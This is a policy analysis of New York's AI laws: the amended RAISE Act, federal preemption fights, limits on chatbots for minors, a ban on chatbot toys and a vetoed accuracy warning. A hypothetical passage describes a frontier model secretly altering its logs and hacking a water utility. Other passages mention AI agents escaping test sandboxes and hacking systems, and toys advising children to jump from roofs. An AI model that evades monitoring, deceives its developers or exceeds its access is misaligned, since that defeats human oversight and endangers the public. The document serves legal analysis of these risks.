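A rule that protects current employees would not apply when a city leaves a post empty, because nobody loses a job. Assemblymember Michaelle Solages, the Assembly sponsor of the New York AI Act, said leaving the posts empty went against the state's commitment to economic opportunity. A law could instead set minimum staffing levels for these offices, but the city would then have to pay for the posts even if AI came to handle the claims well. If the city left them empty and the AI did not work, people applying for food assistance would wait longer.

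## The RAISE Act and the dispute with Washington

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, regulates the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, while the workplace bills deal mainly with companies that use AI. Both houses passed the act on 12 June 2025, Governor Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

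In the meantime, Hochul and the legislature rewrote most of the RAISE Act, and President Trump began a campaign to stop states from regulating AI.

### How the bill changed

Legislators had already weakened the bill before the vote. In May 2025, eight organizations wrote to legislative leaders to oppose an earlier version. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), objected to annual independent audits and to fines based on a company's computing budget and headcount. The version that passed in June included neither the audits nor fines calculated that way.

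Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill's text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, a weaker California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, at first refused but eventually accepted California's text as the base and negotiated some additions. Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would replace it through a chapter amendment. The Senate passed the new text 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

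The table compares the June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the replacement text (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | June 2025 bill | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
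| Unsafe models | No release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban; developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe in detail how the company handles the risk, and the company must follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
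| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Both versions define a frontier model mainly by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations. The switch to revenue matters most for companies that spend heavily on training but sell little. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Under the final law, a company like that would have to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents but would not need a safety plan. The section on fines also applies only to large developers, so the attorney general could not fine a small developer under it for hiding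 an incident.

Revenue is easier to check than computing costs, which the June bill would have required companies to estimate from average cloud prices. But having few customers doesn't make a developer's model any less dangerous.

The sponsors' biggest loss was probably the ban on unsafe models. Under the June bill, a company whose own tests found an unreasonable risk could not have released the model, or even used it internally for most purposes. Now the company chooses its danger thresholds and safeguards, publishes them and has to keep to them. This makes a cautious company's promises legally binding, but it also gives every company a reason to promise as little as it can.

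The ban was also weak because nobody could be sure what "unreasonable" meant. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable". Hochul similarly complained in her approval message that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

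The final law is stricter in a few places. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from a minimum of 100 in the June bill. Both versions also count $1 billion in damage. The final law also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. That could matter a lot, since companies often use their most capable models in-house before releasing them.

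### An imagined incident

Suppose an AI company with $2 billion in annual revenue uses an unreleased frontier model to write software, including at its office in Manhattan. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the logs of the model's activity. By 4 p.m. on Tuesday, her team has worked out that the model was altering the logs to hide what it was doing, and that it broke into the computers of a water utility in Ohio, though nobody was hurt.

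The law applies to this model because the company uses it partly in New York. It might not have applied if the company's California staff had been the model's only users.

The company must then decide whether it has had a "critical safety incident". The law recognizes four kinds:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or is injured as a result
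- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category clearly fits. A model that can secretly enter a water utility's systems might be able to poison a city, so the company should probably report the break-in. If the model had broken into a shoe shop's website instead, the company's lawyers could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased.

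The June bill would have left less room for that argument. It covered any behavior that no user had requested, and any critical failure of a company's controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several cases in which AI agents escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. A case like these might not be reportable under the final law if nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer.

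The company has 72 hours to report an incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Its deadline is 4 p.m. on Friday 5 March, or slightly earlier if Monday's gaps in the logs were enough to support that belief. Under California's 15-day limit, it could wait until 17 March. If the model could still change the chemicals in the water, the company would also have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger.

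The short report gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, describes what happened in plain language and states whether the company was using the model internally. The company can correct the report later. The state office may share it with other agencies and must consider sending it to the attorney general. But New York's Freedom of Information Law does not cover these reports, so the utility's customers might never hear of the break-in from the state. The office's first annual summary is due in January 2028 and will contain only anonymous totals.

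If the company waits until 22 March to report, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. If the company's published safety plan promised to shut down any model that deceived its staff, and the company kept using this one for two weeks, she could sue over that too. It is unclear whether the broken promise would count as a later violation, which carries a maximum of $3 million, so the most the company could owe is between $2 million and $4 million. With $2 billion in annual revenue, the company takes in $1 million about every four and a half hours.

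If the company had reported on time and followed its plan, it would have owed nothing under the RAISE Act for the break-in itself. The utility could not sue under the act, though it might have a claim under other laws. The June bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to make the company stop using the model, which would probably have worried the company more than a fine.

### What each side argued, and what it won

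Bores told Transformer that he wrote the bill because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He said some had released models without publishing safety information. He argued that companies under pressure to raise money or meet a quarterly target have a strong incentive to cut corners, and that a legal minimum protects them from competitors who would undercut them by doing so.

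The eight organizations argued that the bill would burden start-ups, and New York has more than 2,000 AI start-ups. That objection was weak, because few start-ups spend $100 million on training and the revenue test exempts almost all of them from the main duties. They also compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. But under the June bill, a developer was responsible for someone else's misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

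The organizations made a stronger argument against the exemption for Empire AI, a computing project that New York's universities share. They asked why any powerful models should be exempt if such models are dangerous. The final law still has this exemption.

Another objection rests on the First Amendment. *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025), written for a technology trade group, argues that making companies describe how they reduce the risk of harm forces them to speak, which the amendment limits. It relies on a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, whose decisions do not bind courts in New York. The final law still requires these descriptions, so a company could try the argument in a New York court.

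The American Innovators Network, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, Transformer found.

The industry got most of what it wanted. The maximum fines fell by 90%, the ban on unsafe models was dropped, and companies gained about nine more months to prepare. In its statement on the signing, the New York technology group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025).

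The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report on a reasonable belief. They also got higher fines for repeat violations than California has, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Their most valuable gain may be the new office, funded by developer fees, which can write binding rules and consider new reporting requirements without another legislative vote. Because the statute expressly grants this power, a company would find it harder to argue that the office had taken over the legislature's job.

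The dispute continued during Bores's campaign for Congress. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that a group funded by investors in OpenAI and others spent $7.6 million against him, while groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million in his favor. *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026) reports that Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. More AI money was spent for Bores than against him, so his loss is poor evidence that the industry can defeat any legislator who regulates it. The prospect of a $7.6 million campaign against them could still discourage other legislators from trying.

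### Preparing to enforce it

The new office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who will be its deputy director. By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, which must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer that fails to register could owe $1,000 a day.

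On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act and other AI laws. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it.

The office made its first full-time hire about three months before the law takes effect, so it may struggle to assess technical reports from some of the world's richest companies. Nobody has yet had to file an incident report under the act, so there is no evidence of how well the system works.

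### What Trump's order can do

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and sets up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. It also directs the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the department considers onerous.

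A president alone cannot stop states from enforcing their AI laws, though StateScoop describes the order as "banning" them from doing so. Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, needs a basis in the Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts reconsider a murder case to comply with an international court's judgment, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that power.

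The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The group is right about presidents acting alone, but a federal agency can override state law if Congress has given it the authority. In 1988, for example, the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission override New York City's technical standards for cable television. An agency would have a harder time showing that Congress had given it similar authority over AI safety.

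The task force can still sue, most likely by arguing that a state law violates free speech or burdens interstate trade. The trade argument would have to overcome a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork sold in the state, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

Berman and Oberfield predicted that New York's law would face challenges "early and often". Reports on the preparations for January mention no federal lawsuit against it. The test case so far is a court fight over a Colorado law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* A suit against New York would become more likely once the RAISE Act takes effect and a company can point to its costs.

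The order has not discouraged states much either. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models.

### Congress and the White House accord

Congress could pre-empt state AI laws, which Trump's order cannot do. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the largest AI companies would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). New York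 dropped an audit requirement from its own bill before it passed.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to oppose it. It was still a discussion draft in mid-November. If enacted as written, it would probably suspend most of the RAISE Act.

Hochul has also called for a federal law, though a different one. In early September 2026, executives of several major AI companies proposed an industry-wide slowdown. She responded on 9 September with a statement on catastrophic risk, which WLEA's *Hochul Issues A Statement, With A Warning About A.I* (2026) prints in full. She wrote that "States cannot solve this problem alone" and called for strong national standards that put public safety first. She also criticized the Trump administration's proposals for lacking "public incident reporting". New York's law also provides little public reporting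 of incidents, because it keeps individual reports confidential.

On 29 September, the day Hochul met her commission, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

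The accord does not displace state law, because it is a voluntary agreement rather than an act of Congress. It goes further on auditors than the RAISE Act, which only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. But it has the weakness Bores saw in the 2023 commitments, since a company can break a voluntary promise without breaking the law. New York's law could partly fix this. If a large developer included its promise to hire auditors in its published safety plan and then hired none, the attorney general could sue it for failing to follow the plan.

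### One national rule or many?

There are good reasons for a single national rule on frontier models. Companies normally offer the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for all of them. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy", and people in the other 49 states have no vote on what New York requires. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons scientists who can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and New York has no real equivalent.

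Trump adds that heavy regulation would help China. That argument is stronger against a ban or long delays than against a short incident report.

The main case for state action is that Congress has not acted. Bores prefers a federal law but told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". Congress can also learn from state laws what works. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

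The burden of differing state laws also seems fairly small for now. New York copied most of California's text, and a company can satisfy both incident deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Under New York's law, the state office can let developers follow a future federal reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict and developers send the state copies of their reports. California and Illinois have similar provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

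Hochul and the White House disagree more about what a national rule should replace than about whether one would be better. A federal minimum that states could exceed would satisfy Hochul but keep much of the patchwork of state laws that the White House dislikes. A federal maximum would give companies one rule but could leave New Yorkers with less protection if it were weak. For frontier models, a national rule at least as strict as New York's would probably be better than separate state laws, but suspending state laws before such a rule is in force would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

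### Which state measures pre-emption would reach

The RAISE Act is among the New York AI measures most vulnerable in the dispute with Washington, because it regulates how companies develop models. The safety package Hochul plans for January would be vulnerable for the same reason, particularly the idea of putting independent experts inside AI companies.

Rules for employers are less exposed to federal pre-emption. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering state laws "related to AI development". Under the AI Labor Information Act, an insurer reports how AI changed its staffing, which has little to do with how anyone built the model. Congress could still replace the act with a federal reporting law. A broader ban on state laws about AI use would also threaten the act and Bronson's impact assessments. Federal labor law already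 limits any state duty to bargain with unions over AI.

A federal law about AI development probably wouldn't block state taxes on automation, but Congress could restrict them separately. It has barred most state taxes on internet access since 1998.

The state has the most freedom over its own workforce and money. Even Trump's order bars the officials drafting a federal AI law from proposing to override state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The ban on state agencies replacing employees with automated systems therefore looks fairly secure.

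Retraining, wage insurance and paid apprenticeships are safer still, because they spend state money and do not regulate AI companies. But Washington could make them harder to afford by cutting the federal grants that pay for much of New York's existing job training.

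## Chatbots, toys and accuracy warnings: what the governor signed and vetoed

Governor Hochul signed two chatbot laws in the fall of 2026, both concerning children. On 28 October she signed a law limiting how chatbots may talk to minors, and on 24 November she signed a five-year ban on toys that contain AI chatbots. On 20 November she vetoed a much less demanding bill, which would have required companies to display a short warning that AI output may be inaccurate.

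### The companion chatbot rule

A companion chatbot is an AI program designed to simulate a personal relationship, such as a friendship or romance. New York has regulated these programs since 5 November 2025. Their operators must detect signs that users are thinking about suicide or self-harm and refer them to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of each session and after every three hours of continued use, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025). The attorney general enforces these requirements, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention.

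Hochul got the rule through the 2025 budget. Although it protects users of any age, she argued for it by warning that young people who turned to AI for friendship risked "poor social development and dire outcomes" (WSHU public radio, 2025).

The crisis referral is probably more useful than the reminder that the chatbot is software. Most people who talk to a companion chatbot already know that, and someone who uses one for two hours every night would see the reminder only at the start of each session. The rule also does not stop a chatbot from telling a 13-year-old that it loves her.

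It also defines "AI companion" narrowly, covering only programs that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that its product does not qualify, even if many teenagers confide in it.

### Limits on how chatbots talk to minors

The law that Hochul signed in October takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers many more products. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its responses during a conversation. It exempts businesses' internal tools, as well as customer service bots and research or technical assistants that cannot respond on other topics. ChatGPT is covered because it can respond on almost any topic.

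The law lists 12 "unsafe" features. Four concern obvious dangers: promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; sexually explicit material; encouraging a child to keep secrets or avoid seeking help; and putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety limits. The other eight concern simulated companionship. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions
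- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present anything as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- use health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
- deceive minors about being a machine
- use any similar feature that the attorney general adds by regulation.

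Suppose a 15-year-old uses a chatbot for her history homework. It could not answer in the voice of Abraham Lincoln, because it would be presenting itself as a human character. It could not say which of her two essay topics it prefers. If she mentioned that she has dyslexia, it could not use that the next day to simplify her reading.

The limit on chatbot memory could also be dangerous. If a user described suicidal thoughts on Monday and asked an innocent-sounding question about a medicine on Tuesday, the literal text would stop the chatbot from connecting the two. The legislature could fix this with a short safety exception.

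Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, said several of the categories were broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California took a different approach in September, requiring developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and undergo an independent audit. New York's list gives companies clearer instructions on some points, but it also fixes in law what legislators considered harmful in 2026.

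#### Checking ages

A company may offer the listed features to a New Yorker only if it has checked that the person is an adult. This duty applies to every user, so a company can't avoid it by never asking for ages, even though the law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. An adult who refuses to prove their age will have to use the restricted chatbot.

The attorney general can write rules on acceptable methods of checking users' ages. Until those rules are in force, a company must offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must normally delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards. Companies had 65 days to prepare, which LaCasse called "a short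 turnaround" in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not define what counts as a single violation. If each message counted, an operator whose chatbot sent a teenager 40 flattering messages could owe up to $1 million in penalties.

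#### Support and opposition

Supporters pointed to teenagers who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. One was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Attorney General Letitia James, who will enforce the law, helped write the bill, according to *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

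The Assembly passed the bill unanimously in early June. The Business Council of New York State had warned that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The council added in its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose the most.

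"Ban" is too strong, because a chatbot can still explain algebra without flattery or opinions. But companies facing large fines under vague rules may decide that serving teenagers in one state is not worth the risk. The council's point about poorer students would then be serious.

### Five years without chatbot toys

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) goes further by banning anyone from making, distributing or selling a children's toy with an AI companion inside it. The law uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which is a product its maker intends for children aged 12 or under to play with. It takes effect on 22 February 2027, after the 2026 Christmas season, and expires five years later. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day for each violation.

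Its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, called the toys "a Twilight Zone episode come to life". The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes a test of Miko, a robot that large stores sell for under $150. When the tester said they liked jumping off their bunk bed and asked where else they could jump from, Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and told them to be safe. In February 2026, two U.S. senators also found a website where anyone could download thousands of pieces of data about Miko's interactions with particular children.

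In November 2026 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, published further tests. Hughes reported that some toys discussed sexually explicit topics, told children where they might find matches at home or acted upset when a child had to leave. Their safety limits weakened as conversations went on. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026), the governor's office cited a national consumer watchdog's tests of toys marketed to children aged 3 to 12. These were almost certainly the same tests.

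These tests are good evidence that some toys on sale were unsafe. They do not show how often a toy gives dangerous advice to a child who isn't trying to provoke it, but a single piece of advice about matches or rooftops could be enough to cause serious harm. The evidence on children's development is weaker. Gounardes' office said the toys could create emotional dependence and crowd out friendships, and cited a survey in which nearly two thirds of parents worried about lost time with friends and family. The survey measured parents' fears rather than effects on children, and the toys are too new for long-term studies of the children who own them.

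The bad advice that chatbot toys give might be fixable. New York could have required manufacturers to pass safety tests before selling the toys, much as toymakers already test for lead and small parts. AI is improving so quickly that five years is a long time to wait. But better AI could make children's emotional attachment to the toys worse, because a toy that converses more convincingly is harder for a four-year-old to put down.

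#### The missing study

Gounardes described the ban as a pause "so experts can study the impact on kids". His first version, which the New York State Senate published in March, would have required the attorney general and three state offices to report on the toys' risks and benefits within four years. The final text requires no study, although his office was still describing one on the day the bill passed the Senate.

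The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and would prefer a study, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Hochul could order a study, since most of the offices involved report to her. Without a study, legislators may know little more than they do now when they decide in 2032 whether to renew the ban.

Another weakness of the final text is that it uses the narrow 2025 definition of an AI companion. A talking bear that didn't store conversations or ask how a child was feeling might therefore be legal, even if it gave the same advice about jumping.

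The amended bill also limits the attorney general to suing an "operator", meaning someone who "operates or provides" the AI in a toy. The March version let her sue anyone who broke the ban. A toy store that broke the ban might now avoid the penalties by arguing that it only sells the doll and doesn't provide the AI.

### The accuracy warning Hochul vetoed

The vetoed bill was a response to false accusations that Meta's chatbot made against the lawmakers who wrote it. In April 2024 a reporter entered the names of more than a dozen New York lawmakers into the chatbot with the phrase "sexual harassment". For most of them it invented allegations, investigations and punishments, according to City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024). The falsely accused lawmakers included Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, who led the panels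 that handle technology bills.

They introduced a bill within weeks. Vanel's staff checked eight popular chatbots and found that only half consistently warned of possible errors, as City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024) reported. The 2024 version of the bill included penalties of up to $100,000.

The New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025) would have required the owner, licensee or operator of any generative AI system to display a clear notice on its user interface that the output may be inaccurate. Each failure to do so would have carried a penalty of up to $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice. The bill passed both houses on 9 March 2026, according to *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The final version was A.3411-B,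 though the technology trade group NetChoice addressed its objections to the earlier A.3411-A.

Most chatbots would have needed little change to comply. Campbell reported that ChatGPT already shows an accuracy warning, while Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type.

The warning might not have changed anything in the case that inspired the bill, since Meta said in 2024 that it already told users its chatbot might give inaccurate answers. People also tend to stop noticing a warning they see every day.

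#### What opponents said

NetChoice called the requirements vague and the definition of AI too broad. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Hochul on it, though Campbell does not report what they asked for.

The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* sets out the practical case against the bill in the most detail. The council objected that the bill covered creative tools, for which accuracy is often irrelevant, and chatbots available only to a company's own staff. It also objected to the penalties, because a company that failed to show the notice to a million New Yorkers could in theory owe $1 billion, even if nobody was harmed.

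However, its suggested fix was poor. It pointed to a Colorado provision that excuses companies from telling people they are dealing with AI when that is obvious, but someone can know they are using a chatbot and still believe a false answer.

The bill also gave no agency the power to write rules. Vanel had said in 2024 that regulations would settle how the warning should look and how often it should appear. Under the final text, companies would have had to guess what "clearly and conspicuously" meant for a voice assistant with no screen.

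In her veto message, Hochul said she supported guardrails on AI but criticized the bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". She wrote that the bill might create constitutional problems because it would cover artistic or expressive content that isn't meant to be factual.

### Would the warning have survived in court?

Courts apply one of three First Amendment tests to laws that compel speech, as Lawfare, a legal affairs website, explains.

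Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is closely tailored to that reason, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts usually ask whether the law directly advances a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

The easiest test to meet comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under that test, the government can make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the disclosure reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. In 2009 the federal appeals court that covers New York relied on *Zauderer* to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts.

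The accuracy warning on an ordinary chatbot looks a lot like a calorie count, because it is short and true and tells customers something useful about the product. A recent New York case supports this comparison. The state requires stores to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In October 2025, a federal judge rejected retailers' challenge to that law, reasoning that the notice was always accurate because stores had to post it only when it was true, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

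The retailers appealed, and the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) defended the law in February. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, also urged the appeals court to uphold it. The state was defending one compelled notice in court in the same year that Hochul vetoed another partly on constitutional grounds. A loss for the state would strengthen her constitutional argument.

She has a better point about art. If someone asks an image generator for a dragon, there is no real dragon to check the image against. A court might also refuse to apply *Zauderer* to an interactive drama with AI characters, because fiction has full First Amendment protection. But the bill required the warning only on the AI system's interface, so Netflix could have shown a film with AI-generated scenes without any notice.

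Courts would probably not have struck down the whole law over a few unconstitutional applications either. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that someone who challenges an entire law under the First Amendment must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. This law would have applied most often to chatbots that answer factual questions. A film studio might have won an exemption for itself, leaving the rule in place for ChatGPT.

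Hochul's reasoning therefore supports amending the bill more than vetoing it. One sentence exempting creative and internal tools would have met her main objection, and she agreed to sign other bills in the same batch in return for amendments. Vanel said he thought he had agreed on flexible wording with the industry, and he hopes for a compromise in 2027. "If we're disagreeing on the how, I can talk to the governor about that," he told Campbell.

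### The training data bill

The Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, which Gounardes sponsored with Assemblymember Alex Bores, had also passed both houses by June 2026. It would make developers disclose where they got the data they used to train generative AI. It would require more detail about datasets, copyrighted material and personal information than a similar California law does, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. As of 6 December 2026, there was no report of Hochul signing or vetoing it.

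It is also a compelled speech law, and Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged California's version. A federal judge let that law stand for now, treating the disclosures as commercial speech that helps customers choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, Lawfare reported. The case was before a federal appeals court in July, when Columbia University's Knight Institute filed a brief supporting transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). If Hochul wanted a constitutional reason to veto New York's bill, this case would give her a more specific one than she had for the accuracy warning.

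### Why sign two and veto one?

| Measure | Whom it protects | What it demands | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot rule | Users of any age | Crisis referrals and reminders | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| Minors' chatbot law | Under-18s | Age checks and no "unsafe" features | Signed 28 October; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Toy moratorium | Children aged 12 or under | No sales for five years | Signed 24 November; in force from 22 February 2027 |
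| Accuracy warning | Users of any age | A notice on the interface | Vetoed 20 November |
| Training data bill | The general public | Disclosure of data sources | Passed; no reported decision |

Constitutional risk does not explain the pattern of signings and vetoes well. The minors' law restricts what chatbots may say, including opinions, and makes adults prove their age to get the full product. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, although in 2025 it let Texas require age checks on pornography websites. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, but the minors' law looks harder to defend than a one-line warning. NetChoice had also made the compelled speech argument against a bill requiring warning labels on social media, but Hochul signed it in December 2025.

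Business opposition cannot fully explain the governor's choices either, because the Business Council opposed the minors' bill and the Toy Association opposes the moratorium. The film industry may have had some influence. It lobbied on the accuracy bill, and Hochul's concern for artistic content is the one a studio would most likely raise.

The difference in breadth better explains why Hochul signed the minors' law and vetoed the accuracy bill. The accuracy bill had no exemptions, while the minors' law leaves out internal tools and most customer service bots. But Hochul could have narrowed the accuracy bill through an amendment, so its breadth explains why she objected to it better than why she vetoed it.

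The governor's decisions seem to depend most on whom a bill protects. Both bills she signed were for children, and the companion rule, which also covers adults, was her own proposal and dealt with suicide. A governor who vetoes a child safety bill has to answer to parents, but few voters will miss a warning that ChatGPT already displays. Her decision on the training data bill will test this explanation, because the bill has nothing to do with children and technology companies have lobbied against it. If she signs it without major changes, the accuracy bill's drafting was probably a bigger problem than the fact that it wasn't aimed at children.

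## The New York City Council questions AI companies

On 5 October 2026, six days after Governor Hochul met her commission, the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under oath at City Hall. The hearing covered the risks of AI and ten bills meant to reduce them. As far as news coverage shows, the council had not voted on any of the bills by 6 December.

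Since 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, a rule on AI hiring software, and the results are a useful guide to how the new bills might work.

### Why Menin called the hearing

*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Council Speaker Julie Menin called the hearing after several AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of federal agencies. She also cited warnings from whistleblowers and AI executives. Menin thinks cities should act when Washington does not, and once taught a course at Columbia University called "When Cities Take the Lead".

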